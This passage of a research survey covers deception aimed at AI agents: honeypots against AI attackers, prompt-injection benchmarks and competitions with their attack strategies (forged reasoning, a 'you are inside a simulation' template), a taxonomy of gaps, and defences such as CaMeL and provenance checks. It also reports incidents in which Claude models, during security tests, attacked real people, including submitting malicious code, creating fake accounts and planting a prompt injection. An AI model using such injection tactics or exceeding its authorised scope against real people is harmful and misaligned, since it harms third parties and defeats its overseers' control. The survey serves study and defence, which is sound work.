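Recognition also doesn't always change what an agent does. ARTEX reported some item as a decoy or trap in ten of its runs against the copied applications. In five of those reports, it also presented another planted item as genuine. Roh and colleagues relate this to a finding by Prinos, Brush and Denton that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. That study compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper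 from the security company Horizon3.ai, draws on the study and concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than on people.

A defender can benefit even if an intruder only suspects deception. The security company Tracebit quotes advice that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat conference after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI recommended fake credentials and other deception because an attacker that can't tell whether a password is real or an alarm will slow down. This is ambiguity-increasing deception, and *Rouxii* cites a study showing that it works on people. Among 130 professional attackers, those who knew that deception might be present made less progress, even when they couldn't identify the decoys.

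*Rouxii* offers some evidence that AI agents react similarly. The agents first said what they would do next, then answered again after a warning that honeypots were present. Agents without the special knowledge dropped 23.0% of the targets they had planned to attack, and agents with it dropped 40.1%. The targets included real services, so a rumour of decoys might protect real machines. However, the agents only stated their plans and didn't have to carry them out.

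### What each builder can control

The table places the staged environments in the military categories. Pappa and Roberts cite Bell and Whaley's framework themselves. All the placements are inferences from the published definitions.

| Staged material | Mechanism | Form | Main effect sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passages in POTEMKIN | Inventing | Ruse | False certainty |
| Circular references in POTEMKIN | Inventing, then decoying | Display | Wasted effort |
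| Traps in AgentLSD | Decoying or inventing | Display or ruse | Wasted effort or a wrong answer |
| Decoy machines in *Perry* | Decoying, then mimicking | Display | Delay and detection |
| CHeaT's cloaks, honey-tokens and traps | Masking, inventing and decoying | Mostly ruses | Disruption and detection |
| AgentSnare's growing decoy | Decoying, then inventing | Display | False certainty of success |
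| The copied application (Roh and colleagues) | Mimicking, then masking | Display | False certainty of success |
| The fake key (Ghifiardi) | Mimicking | Ruse | Detection |
| HoneyContent's storylines | Inventing | Ruse inside a display | False certainty |

None of these is a feint or a demonstration. Most are meant to make the target certain of something false or to waste its time, and doubt is the goal only in OpenAI's advice.

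The three kinds of builder work under different limits. An attacker targeting an honest agent usually controls a few conduits and can't change the rest of the world. POTEMKIN gives its imaginary attacker an unusually strong position because the agent can't check its tools against anything else, whereas a real purchasing assistant might call a supplier or ask its manager. But POTEMKIN's attacker prepares its falsehoods in advance, while a real one could watch the agent and adjust them.

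Because a defender owns the network, it can come close to the position of the British with their double agents. After the switch to the copied application, the defender controls nearly everything the intruder learns about its target and can watch each command for feedback. But the defender has to keep the real service working for legitimate users, and it doesn't choose the intruder's model, instructions or prior knowledge. *Rouxii* shows how much those instructions can matter. Anyone can study a popular honeypot and write down how to recognise it, and the defender can't take that knowledge back.

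An evaluator has more control than an attacker or a defender. It can set the agent's instructions as well as its surroundings, and it knows the right answer. It can also run the same task without the deception and compare the agent's responses. Attackers and defenders normally don't see what the agent would have done otherwise.

Even an evaluator doesn't control the environment completely. ARTEX kept its database from one task to the next, and in 147 of 176 recorded runs its tools returned records from other tasks. Roh and colleagues' main result held when they left out tasks with records of the same weakness, but they couldn't tell whether the other records had helped the attacker or misled it.

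The instructions evaluators give an agent also affect the result. Golinelli and colleagues told their agents nothing about traps, while Roh and colleagues told theirs to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and to verify them. Comparing the two sets of results can't show which deception is stronger, because the agents started with different reasons to be suspicious.

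## Which kinds of deception do current red-team tests leave out?

Most standard red-team tests deceive the agent in only one way, by planting a command in text it reads while it works, although an evaluator can fabricate almost anything the agent sees. The scores measure how well an agent resists planted commands. They are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a missing recall notice or a false safety report that contains no command.

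### What the main tests contain

Much of the later work builds on a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. Agents carry out office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in simulated applications, where emails, files and web pages have slots for attack text. A program then inspects the applications to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's task or both. The benchmark has 629 security cases, which come from pairing the user tasks in each application with the attacker goals for that application:

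40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629.

The tests vary mostly in the work that the attack interrupts. They include only 27 attacker goals, and the main attack in the original experiments was one generic message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first. This attack succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best-performing agents, and 8% of the time when a second program screened for attacks.

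InjecAgent, also from 2024, is simpler. Debenedetti and colleagues describe it as feeding the model a single adversarial tool output in one simulated turn. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) cites InjecAgent's results for 30 agents, in which attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 24% of the time, or 47% when an extra prompt reinforced the attacker's instructions.

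Later benchmarks mainly improved the commands or placed them in different content. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a model rewrites each attack over six rounds, but success still means the agent completes the injected task. WASP places commands in web content. Franklin and colleagues cite its finding that simple commands partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios, though attackers reached their full goal far less often.

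Public competitions draw on many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks through outside material had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks in the user's own messages. The organisers sorted successes by the rule the agent broke, such as confidentiality. A forged order and a false invoice would therefore fall into the same category if they led to the same forbidden payment.

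*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. Attackers usually had to make the agent do something harmful and, as an added requirement, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email tells an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and omit it from a summary. Under the coding rule, the forged order is mimicking aimed at the agent, and hiding the deadline is masking aimed at the user.

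Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those met the other requirements for success. The published rate therefore leaves out many attacks that caused the harmful action but that the user could have noticed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

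Dziemian and colleagues also used language models to sort the attempts by strategy, then finalized a list of 27 strategies by hand. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, followed by telling the agent to stop thinking critically and by promising rewards or threatening punishment. In the most reusable template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Close variants worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. This reverses the usual staged environment, because the attacker persuades the agent that its real surroundings are fake.

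*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a broader test, in which a model puts pressure on an agent over 25 turns. Its library has 11 families of traps, including impersonation, fabricated citations and the gradual erosion of a policy. In one example, a coding agent resisted direct requests for protected information but eventually revealed it. Agents using Claude Opus 4.7 had a median score of 9.0 for resisting manipulation, and those using GPT 5.5 scored 7.5. Different models judged the two groups, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The paper also gives no results by trap family, so it's unclear which kinds of deception lowered the scores.

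Developers publish their test results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists three groups of safety tests for agents: malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection. Anthropic used the same list for Claude Opus 5. The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the November card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in agents. Of the three groups, only prompt injection clearly involves an outsider misleading the agent.

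Recent models do well on those tests. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models when commands are hidden in material such as emails, files and tool responses.

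An attack's success can depend as much on the conduit as on the model. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the agent worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies here.

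The table places the main tests under the coding rule. The placements are inferences, because none of these tests uses Bell and Whaley's categories.

| Test | Where the attack appears | Main tactics | How the results are sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Emails, files, web pages and other tool data | Mimicking | Application |
| InjecAgent | One tool output | Mimicking | Type of harm |
| WASP | Web content | Mimicking | Partial or full takeover |
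| 2025 competition | User messages and outside material | Mimicking, repackaging | Rule broken |
| 2026 competition | Part of one outside source | Mimicking, with repackaging and inventing | Type of agent, strategy |
| ProofAgent Harness | Conversation | Mimicking, inventing, repackaging | Subject area, quality scored |
| System cards | Web pages, files, tool responses, screens | Mimicking | Setting, number of attempts, safeguards |

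### A grid of tactics and conduits

A second table can show what these tests miss. Its rows are Bell and Whaley's six tactics, plus conditioning and feints, which the six don't cover. Its columns group the purchasing assistant's eight conduits into four. Web pages, documents, messages, tool results and tool descriptions share a column because the agent reads them as text during a task. A screenshot of a web page counts as a web page.

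A reader can repeat the count with these rules:

1. Include only deception aimed at an agent working for its owner, or at the image model it relies on. Leave out attacks on people and decoys for intruders.
2. Count an attack under both its primary and its secondary category.
3. Mark a cell "measured" if one of the main tests gives a separate success rate for a scenario or strategy that uses the tactic.
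4. Mark it "demonstrated" if no main test does so, but a study or incident described in this or an earlier section shows the tactic affecting an agent or image model.
5. Mark every other cell "empty".

| | Text read during the task | Document collections | Memory | Images and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Demonstrated: shortened pages | Empty | Empty | Demonstrated: printed patches |
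| Repackaging | Measured: harmful commands joined to harmless ones | Demonstrated: sound evidence made to look stale | Empty | Empty |
| Dazzling | Demonstrated: decoy problems | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Mimicking | Measured: injected commands | Demonstrated: commands in retrieved documents | Demonstrated: false user preferences | Demonstrated: printed orders |
| Inventing | Measured: false threats and rewards | Demonstrated: false passages | Demonstrated: wrong product numbers | Empty |
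| Decoying | Demonstrated: dark patterns | Demonstrated: circular references | Empty | Demonstrated: a false police car |
| Conditioning | Demonstrated: pressure over many turns | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Feints and demonstrations | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Of the 32 cells, three are measured, 13 are demonstrated and 16 are empty. An empty cell means only that none of these works measures or demonstrates the attack. Somebody may have tried it elsewhere.

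All three measured cells are in the first column and involve commands. Inventing counts as measured only because competitors backed their commands with made-up threats and rewards. AgentDojo, the 2026 competition and ProofAgent Harness give no separate rate for false evidence without a command, such as a forged glove test. Specialised studies have measured such evidence, but an agent could score perfectly on AgentDojo and still believe every forged certificate. This gap appears only when the coder records, in addition to the six tactics, whether the falsehood concerns the world or the authority behind a message.

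### Other ways to classify the same attacks

*AI Agent Traps* sorts attacks mainly by the part of the agent they target. Franklin and colleagues divide five of its six classes into 18 named types and leave the sixth, attacks on the human overseer, undivided. The class for attacks on perception, for example, includes commands hidden in web code and image data. The class for attacks on action includes getting an agent to start a second agent that follows the attacker's instructions.

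Their scheme covers some attacks that the military grid would miss. In a congestion trap, an attacker broadcasts a signal that sends many similar agents after the same limited resource. The signal might be true. For example, a seller could overwhelm a rival's shop by telling thousands of purchasing agents about a genuine discount there. No category of falsehood fits this attack, which is closer to Soviet reflexive control than to deception.

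Franklin and colleagues also say that many of their categories lack standard benchmarks, so the finding that tests are scarce isn't unique to the military grid. The evidence for the attacks is less clear. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as saying that every type has a documented proof of concept, but the paper calls attacks split into fragments "more hypothetical" and attacks on the human overseer largely unexplored.

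Other schemes divide attacks by the attacker's progress or purpose. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE, groups techniques by tactical aim, such as gaining access, remaining in a system or stealing data. The NIST catalogue groups attacks by the attacker's objective, which may be to disrupt a system, corrupt its output, expose private data or enable misuse. In their promptware kill chain, Schneier and colleagues assume that malicious text will get into the system, and they look for ways to stop the attack at a later stage.

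*The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) starts from Boyd's military decision loop and divides attacks into four phases: corrupting what the agent perceives, corrupting its reasoning, spreading to other agents and causing lasting harm. The paper offers this scheme partly as a way to check whether a set of defences is complete. The scheme uses a military model of decisions but not the military categories of deception.

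That difference matters for attacks that remove information. Piccardo and colleagues describe the attacker's aim in the first phase as maximising

p(payload ∈ Cₜ),

where Cₜ is the agent's context at time t and the payload is the attacker's text. A supplier who hides a recall notice wants to minimise p(notice ∈ Cₜ) and may add no text at all. Franklin and colleagues likewise define a trap as content embedded in a web page or other digital resource, and the promptware kill chain begins when malicious text enters the system.

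### Does the military grid reveal anything new?

A gap counts as new here if a military category identifies a kind of attack that neither these schemes nor the main tests list separately. Three of the five candidates that seemed promising do not meet this criterion.

| Candidate | Closest entry elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld truth | Placing information where models use it poorly (*AI Agent Traps*) | Passes |
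| Overload | Disrupting availability (NIST), flooding with chaff data (ATLAS) | Fails |
| Conditioning | Gradual policy erosion (ProofAgent Harness), tools that turn malicious (*MCP-38*) | Fails |
| Feints | Flooding with chaff data (ATLAS) | Passes, without evidence that it works |
| Coordinated stories | False identities and divided instructions (*AI Agent Traps*) | Fails |

Withheld truth is the strongest argument for using the grid. NIST's class for corrupted output is broad enough to include it, but the other schemes have no entry for a fact that somebody has removed. The grid deserves only limited credit, though, because Chen and colleagues measured the effect of shortened pages without using military categories, and a tester could find the same gap by asking whether an attack adds, changes or removes information.

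A fair test of withheld truth must give the agent some way to learn the missing fact. For example, an evaluator could remove a glove recall from the supplier's page but leave it on the safety regulator's website. The test would measure whether the agent checks the regulator's website before buying. Running the same task with the recall still on the supplier's page would show how often the agent buys recalled gloves anyway.

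Current red-team tests leave out overload, which computer security has treated as a separate problem for decades. AgentDojo includes a related measurement, the share of user tasks that an agent completes correctly under attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues interpret as resistance to denial of service. Most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points. But the attacks are injected commands, so the results don't show how agents cope with a 900-page file. Dazzling in Bell and Whaley's narrower sense, confusion about details, also remains untested.

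Existing catalogues already cover two forms of conditioning: pressure that wears down a policy and tools that become malicious after an update. The military comparison adds only the question of whether a long record of honest service makes an agent less careful, and the evidence on track records suggests that the effect may be small.

No scheme considered here lists the feint, an attack that the target is meant to notice so that it misses another. ATLAS includes a similar attack, chaff data, which floods a system with false detections and wastes analysts' time, but a feint can be a single believable threat. The standard tests would also score a feint incorrectly. If an agent rejects a crude command on a supplier's page, AgentDojo records that the attack failed without checking whether the agent then trusted the false safety rating beside it.

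*AI Agent Traps* already covers coordinated stories in its entries on false identities and divided instructions, and Franklin wrote on X that traps can be "chained, layered, or distributed". However, few tests cover them. Dziemian and colleagues gave each attacker control of part of one source and each agent one turn, so no participant could arrange for a second source to confirm a lie.

### Could the gaps be unimportant?

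An empty cell may mean that the attack is impractical or that a simpler one works better. For example, an attacker doesn't need a feint if the agent obeys the first command it reads. Test designers also have good reason to start with injected commands. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of them on real websites, while few popular sites appeared to alter their pages specifically for agents.

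An empty cell therefore does not justify a benchmark without other evidence. Some evidence supports a benchmark for withheld truth, since shortened pages changed models' answers far more often than ordinary variation did, and a website owner can easily remove a paragraph. Attackers will also have more reason to try methods without commands as models get better at rejecting commands.

The case for feints is weaker. A feint works partly because troops sent to one bridge can't defend another, but an agent that checks every page in the same way doesn't have to neglect one page to check another. Feints are more likely to work where attention is limited, such as when an agent has a fixed number of steps or a manager reads only the most alarming warning. A small experiment would be enough to show whether a larger one is worthwhile.

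### Could coders find any gap they like?

The categories overlap, so a coder looking for a gap could create one by moving an attack out of a cell. For example, counting only primary categories changes the totals to one measured cell, 12 demonstrated and 19 empty. The inventing cell is no longer measured, because the false threats only support a command, and repackaging in task text drops from measured to demonstrated. The cells for decoy problems, sound evidence made to look stale and circular references become empty.

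The number of gaps therefore depends on the counting rule and shouldn't be used as a score. The two candidates that passed get the same result under both rules. Masking in task text stays at "demonstrated", and feints stay empty. A sensible safeguard is to report a gap only if it appears under both rules, and to publish the code given to each attack so that others can challenge it.

### How to test the scheme

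Agreement between coders is the first thing to measure. Two people who had not helped to design the scheme would independently assign a primary category to the same attacks. Cohen's kappa then corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of attacks on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance.

A useful sample would include many attacks from every category and some ordinary sales material that isn't deceptive. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 successful attacks, but most would probably count as mimicking. If each coder puts 90% of a sample under mimicking and 10% under inventing, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is then only 0.72, even if the coders agree on 95% of the attacks. The same people should also code the sample with the existing scheme in *AI Agent Traps*, to show whether the military categories are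 harder to apply.

The scheme should also predict something, because coders can agree perfectly on categories that serve no purpose. For example, a model that falls for one attack in a category should be likely to fall for others in it, even when the wording and conduit change. The POTEMKIN experiments offer weak evidence for this, because the features that helped explain failures on false content barely predicted failures on false trails. A larger study would have to account for the general strength of each attack, since differences in strength could hide any effect of category. In the 2026 competition, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5.

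The harder test is whether the grid helps people find new attacks. Researchers could give three equally skilled teams the same agent, time and budget. One team would use the military grid, another would use the scheme in *AI Agent Traps*, and the third would use no scheme. Judges who didn't know which team produced each attack would count the attacks that worked and had no close match in earlier catalogues. If the team with the grid found no more than the others, the military categories might still help people describe attacks, but testers would have little reason to use them to search for new ones.

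## Which defences work against which kinds of deception?

Developers have built most defences for AI agents to stop planted commands, which are also the most common attack in tests. These defences have improved a great deal, but they don't protect against deception that involves no command, such as a false price or a missing recall notice. Protecting against that requires checking facts and sources, and intelligence services have developed methods for doing so.

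### Detecting commands and training models to refuse them

An injection detector is a program, often a small language model, that reads incoming material and blocks text that looks like an instruction. The detector tested on AgentDojo faced mainly one generic message, but a real attacker can rewrite a blocked message and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences this way, including detectors and specially trained models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the rate was above 90% for most of them when attackers adapted.

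Adversarial training includes an adapting attacker in the training process. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes using self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another, to train a model that attacks other models. OpenAI uses this model to find weaknesses and fix them before release. It built the model partly because its latest models had already reached the ceiling of the usual robustness tests.

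Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for one of its current models. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, in which the command arrives in outside material. The difference matters to an agent that reads thousands of web pages. If every attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 24 attempts, because

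1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50.

Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker may need fewer attempts if they learn from each failure, or may never succeed if they keep trying variants of a bad idea.

A detector would need access to the correct price to block a false one. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in web pages still has to use the facts in them, so it could still accept the false price.

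### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to prioritise instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts the developer's instructions first, the user's second and text from tools last. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher priority. For the purchasing assistant, the company's spending limit would override any conflicting instruction on a supplier's page.

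This works only if the model can tell who is speaking. The open models that Ye and colleagues probed judged that mainly by style, so an attacker who sounds enough like the user may receive the user's rank. The ranking is also a learned habit that no outside program enforces.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A stronger approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits what a fooled model can do. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. For the purchasing assistant, it would work like this:

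1. The company asks for 200 pairs of cut-resistant gloves from the cheapest certified supplier.
2. The first model sees only this request. It writes a plan in computer code: open the suppliers' pages, extract a price and a certificate number from each, discard suppliers without a certificate, and order from the cheapest one left.
3. The second model reads the pages and fills in the prices and certificate numbers. It has no access to tools.
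4. The ordinary program carries out the plan. It records where each value came from and checks the company's security rules before every action.

Suppose a supplier's page contains a forged order to email the company's price list to a stranger. The second model may treat the order as genuine, but it can return only a price and a certificate number. The plan has no step for sending email, and the first model never receives the page, so it can't add one in response to the order.

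Now suppose the page lists the gloves at $4 a pair, although the supplier will charge $9. The second model correctly copies the $4. The program compares it with the other prices, finds that it is the lowest and places the order. The company has bought from a dishonest supplier even though every part of the system worked as designed.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let q be the company's request, d the data from the web, p the plan and a the resulting action. Then

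p = P(q) and a = p(d).

The attacker controls some of d and can use it to change the action, because the company wants the agent's choice of gloves to depend on their prices. The attacker can't change the plan this way, because the plan depends only on q.

A forged order can also succeed in a weaker form. The page might tell the second model to report a price of $4 when the visible price is $9, which has the same effect as a false price. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't stop attacks that only change the content of a text, such as by making the summary of an email misleading.

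On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. CaMeL does worse on some tasks because the steps depend on something the agent must read first, as when the user asks it to carry out the requests in an email.

Related designs make similar trade-offs. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues label data by how trustworthy and how secret it is, and a program checks the labels before each action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collect several such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). None of these designs checks whether a supplier is telling the truth.

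Security rules can catch some lies by comparing a value with something the company already knows. For example, a program could refuse to pay an account that isn't on an approved list, or pause when a price is 40% below the last order. These rules protect against the particular lies somebody thought of in advance.

### Checking where information came from

A provenance check is used to find out who produced a piece of information and whether anyone has altered it. One common method is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if the document changes. If testing laboratories signed their reports, a supplier couldn't forge one. A signature would also have distinguished Postmark's real email tool from the malicious copy.

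A signature proves who wrote something but not that it is true, so a supplier can sign a false price and a dishonest developer can sign a harmful update. To guard against harmful updates, the agent's owner can store a fingerprint of each tool's code and description and require a new review when either changes. This can catch tools that behave well at first and later turn harmful, provided the reviewer looks closely enough to find one added line.

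Provenance records would also help protect an agent's memory. An entry about a supplier's shipment failing inspection is much less persuasive if the agent can see that it came from the supplier's competitor. Provenance does not help with missing information, because a supplier can remove a recall notice from a page and still give the page a valid signature.

### Checking elsewhere and asking a person

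Independent cross-checking is the most direct defence against both false and withheld facts. The assistant could look up a certificate in the laboratory's own register and search the safety regulator's website for recalls. Both sources have to be outside the supplier's control, as Jones's dilemma implies. Korn's comparison offers some support for this defence, because the system that sifted through thousands of passages was misled by a planted claim far less often than the one that read only a few.

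Agents don't always check tool results unprompted, though Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents could detect inconsistencies in them when explicitly asked. They suggest that training usually discourages a model from disputing what it receives, much as it can lead a model to agree with its user. They also recommend several layers of defence, because an agent that resists false content may still follow a false trail. Checking also takes time, so more of it may help an attacker who wants to waste the agent's time.

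Human approval can stop a bad order at the last moment. It is weakest when the manager sees only the agent's summary, because the agent has already filtered the evidence. A manager who reads "cheapest certified supplier, $4 a pair" has no reason to object. Showing the original page, the laboratory's entry and the last price paid would give the manager evidence to judge the order by.

Another problem is that users who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without thinking, as Debenedetti and colleagues warn. A deception planner would recognise this as conditioning. Some attacks need no action by the user at all, and Cross cites EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data this way.

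### Counterdeception

The U.S. Army manual devotes an appendix to counterdeception, which means detecting an opponent's deception and limiting or exploiting its effects. The manual's planning chain starts from the action the deceiver wants, so a defender can start there too. The defender can ask who gains if the assistant places a given order, what the assistant must believe to place it, and which conduits supplied that belief. The manual says deception may also aim to cause delay, waste resources or make the target reveal its intentions. An assistant that suddenly needs 50 steps for a routine purchase therefore deserves attention even if its answer looks right.

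A defender who discovers a deception can ignore it, expose it, block it or pretend to believe it. Pretending may reveal more about the deceiver, but a company that is only trying to buy gloves is usually best off buying them from another seller.

Intelligence analysts have a more systematic method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, explained it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then asks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is often not the one with the most evidence for it.

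Suppose the assistant has found an unusually cheap offer:

| Evidence | If the offer is honest | If the offer is false |
|---|---|---|
| The page shows a safety certificate | Expected | Expected |
| The price is 40% below other suppliers' | Unusual | Expected |
| Five reviews praise the gloves | Expected | Expected |
| The laboratory's register has no such certificate | Very unlikely | Expected |

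The certificate and the reviews look reassuring but barely help, since a dishonest supplier would provide both. The missing register entry matters most. In terms of probability, each piece of evidence E changes the odds of deception by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

P(E | false offer) / P(E | honest offer).

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Heuer warned analysts not to rule out deception just because they had seen no sign of it, since a good deceiver leaves few signs. He advised them to keep the possibility open until a systematic search had found nothing. This is sound advice for a spy agency facing a capable enemy, but an AI agent that followed it everywhere could never finish an order. The agent might also start to treat the lack of signs as evidence of deception.

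A checklist in *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer and Pherson, 2010) helps analysts decide when to seriously consider deception. The analyst asks whether the opponent has a motive to deceive, an opportunity to reach the target and the means to do it. The analyst also considers the opponent's past conduct, how easily someone could manipulate each source, and whether the evidence agrees with other sources. The glove supplier has a motive and controls its own page, so its safety claims need outside support. It probably can't alter the national regulator's database.

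The evidence that these methods improve human judgment is mixed. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses with untrained colleagues from the same group. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probability judgments were slightly less accurate.

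Both methods are mostly untested as ways to protect AI agents, and there appear to be no published trials of the full procedures on agents under attack. Instructions can help with narrower problems. For example, agents that were given a description of common honeypots recognised nearly all of them. It is unknown whether a list of general questions would have a similar effect on a purchasing assistant.

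### When most alarms are false

Deception may be rare, and rarity makes even a good detector unreliable. Suppose that 1% of the environments an agent enters are staged, and that a detector flags 90% of the staged ones and 5% of the real ones. The rates are invented for illustration. Out of 10,000 environments, the results would be:

| | Staged | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
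| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged environments, or about 15%, are staged. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Before the alarm, the odds that an environment is staged are 1 to 99. The alarm multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, so they become 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15%.

Catching more of the staged environments hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. If the detector caught all 100, that share would rise only to 17%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the detector flagged 0.9% of real environments, about half its flags would be correct. The share also rises where staged environments are more common. In a laboratory where 20% of environments were staged, about 82% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

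A second detector can also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 81 of the 90 staged environments and about 25 of the 495 real ones. About 77% of the environments flagged twice would be staged. But requiring both flags would miss 19 staged environments instead of 10. Two detectors built on the same model would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

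*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. To look for others in its records, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The 9.2 million results weren't strictly false alarms, because the first scan looked for internet access rather than misconduct, but nobody could have responded to each one as a break-in.

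How an agent should respond to an alarm depends on the costs. The owner would have to pay to check all 585 flagged environments further to catch the 90 staged ones, so the check is worthwhile if the loss it prevents in each staged environment is more than 6.5 times its cost. A phone call to the supplier easily meets that standard when the order is worth thousands of dollars, but cancelling every flagged order probably doesn't.

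### When an agent takes real people for fakes

False suspicion can cause harm as well as waste time. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network in a security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

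In the most serious run, the model targeted the maintainer of an unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and planted a prompt injection for other AI coding assistants. Its reasoning described the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning invented characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

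Nobody had set out to make Mythos 5 believe the maintainer was fake, so this wasn't deception of the agent under the coding rule. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, Claude had at least received false information. It was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. This was the testers' mistake, so it also falls outside the definition of deception.

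In August, AISI's researchers still didn't know how far the agent had "believed it was in a fictional test scenario" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In October, the institute tried to find out by replaying the scene. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes that investigation in full.

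The replays used the model's own notes. When a long task fills an agent's context, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. The original summary called real people "personas", which presented an earlier guess as fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such wording with neutral terms. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the target lay outside the authorised scope, and that an attack would affect real people. Each replay started just before the malicious code went in and lasted up to 50 turns. Another program generated fake results for all the tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

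For each version of the summary, the researchers let the model continue the task and separately asked it about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

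This is good evidence that the attack didn't depend on the model believing the maintainer was fake. If it had, information that changed the model's answers should also have changed its behaviour. A direct prohibition worked much better than the information, although it still failed in three runs.

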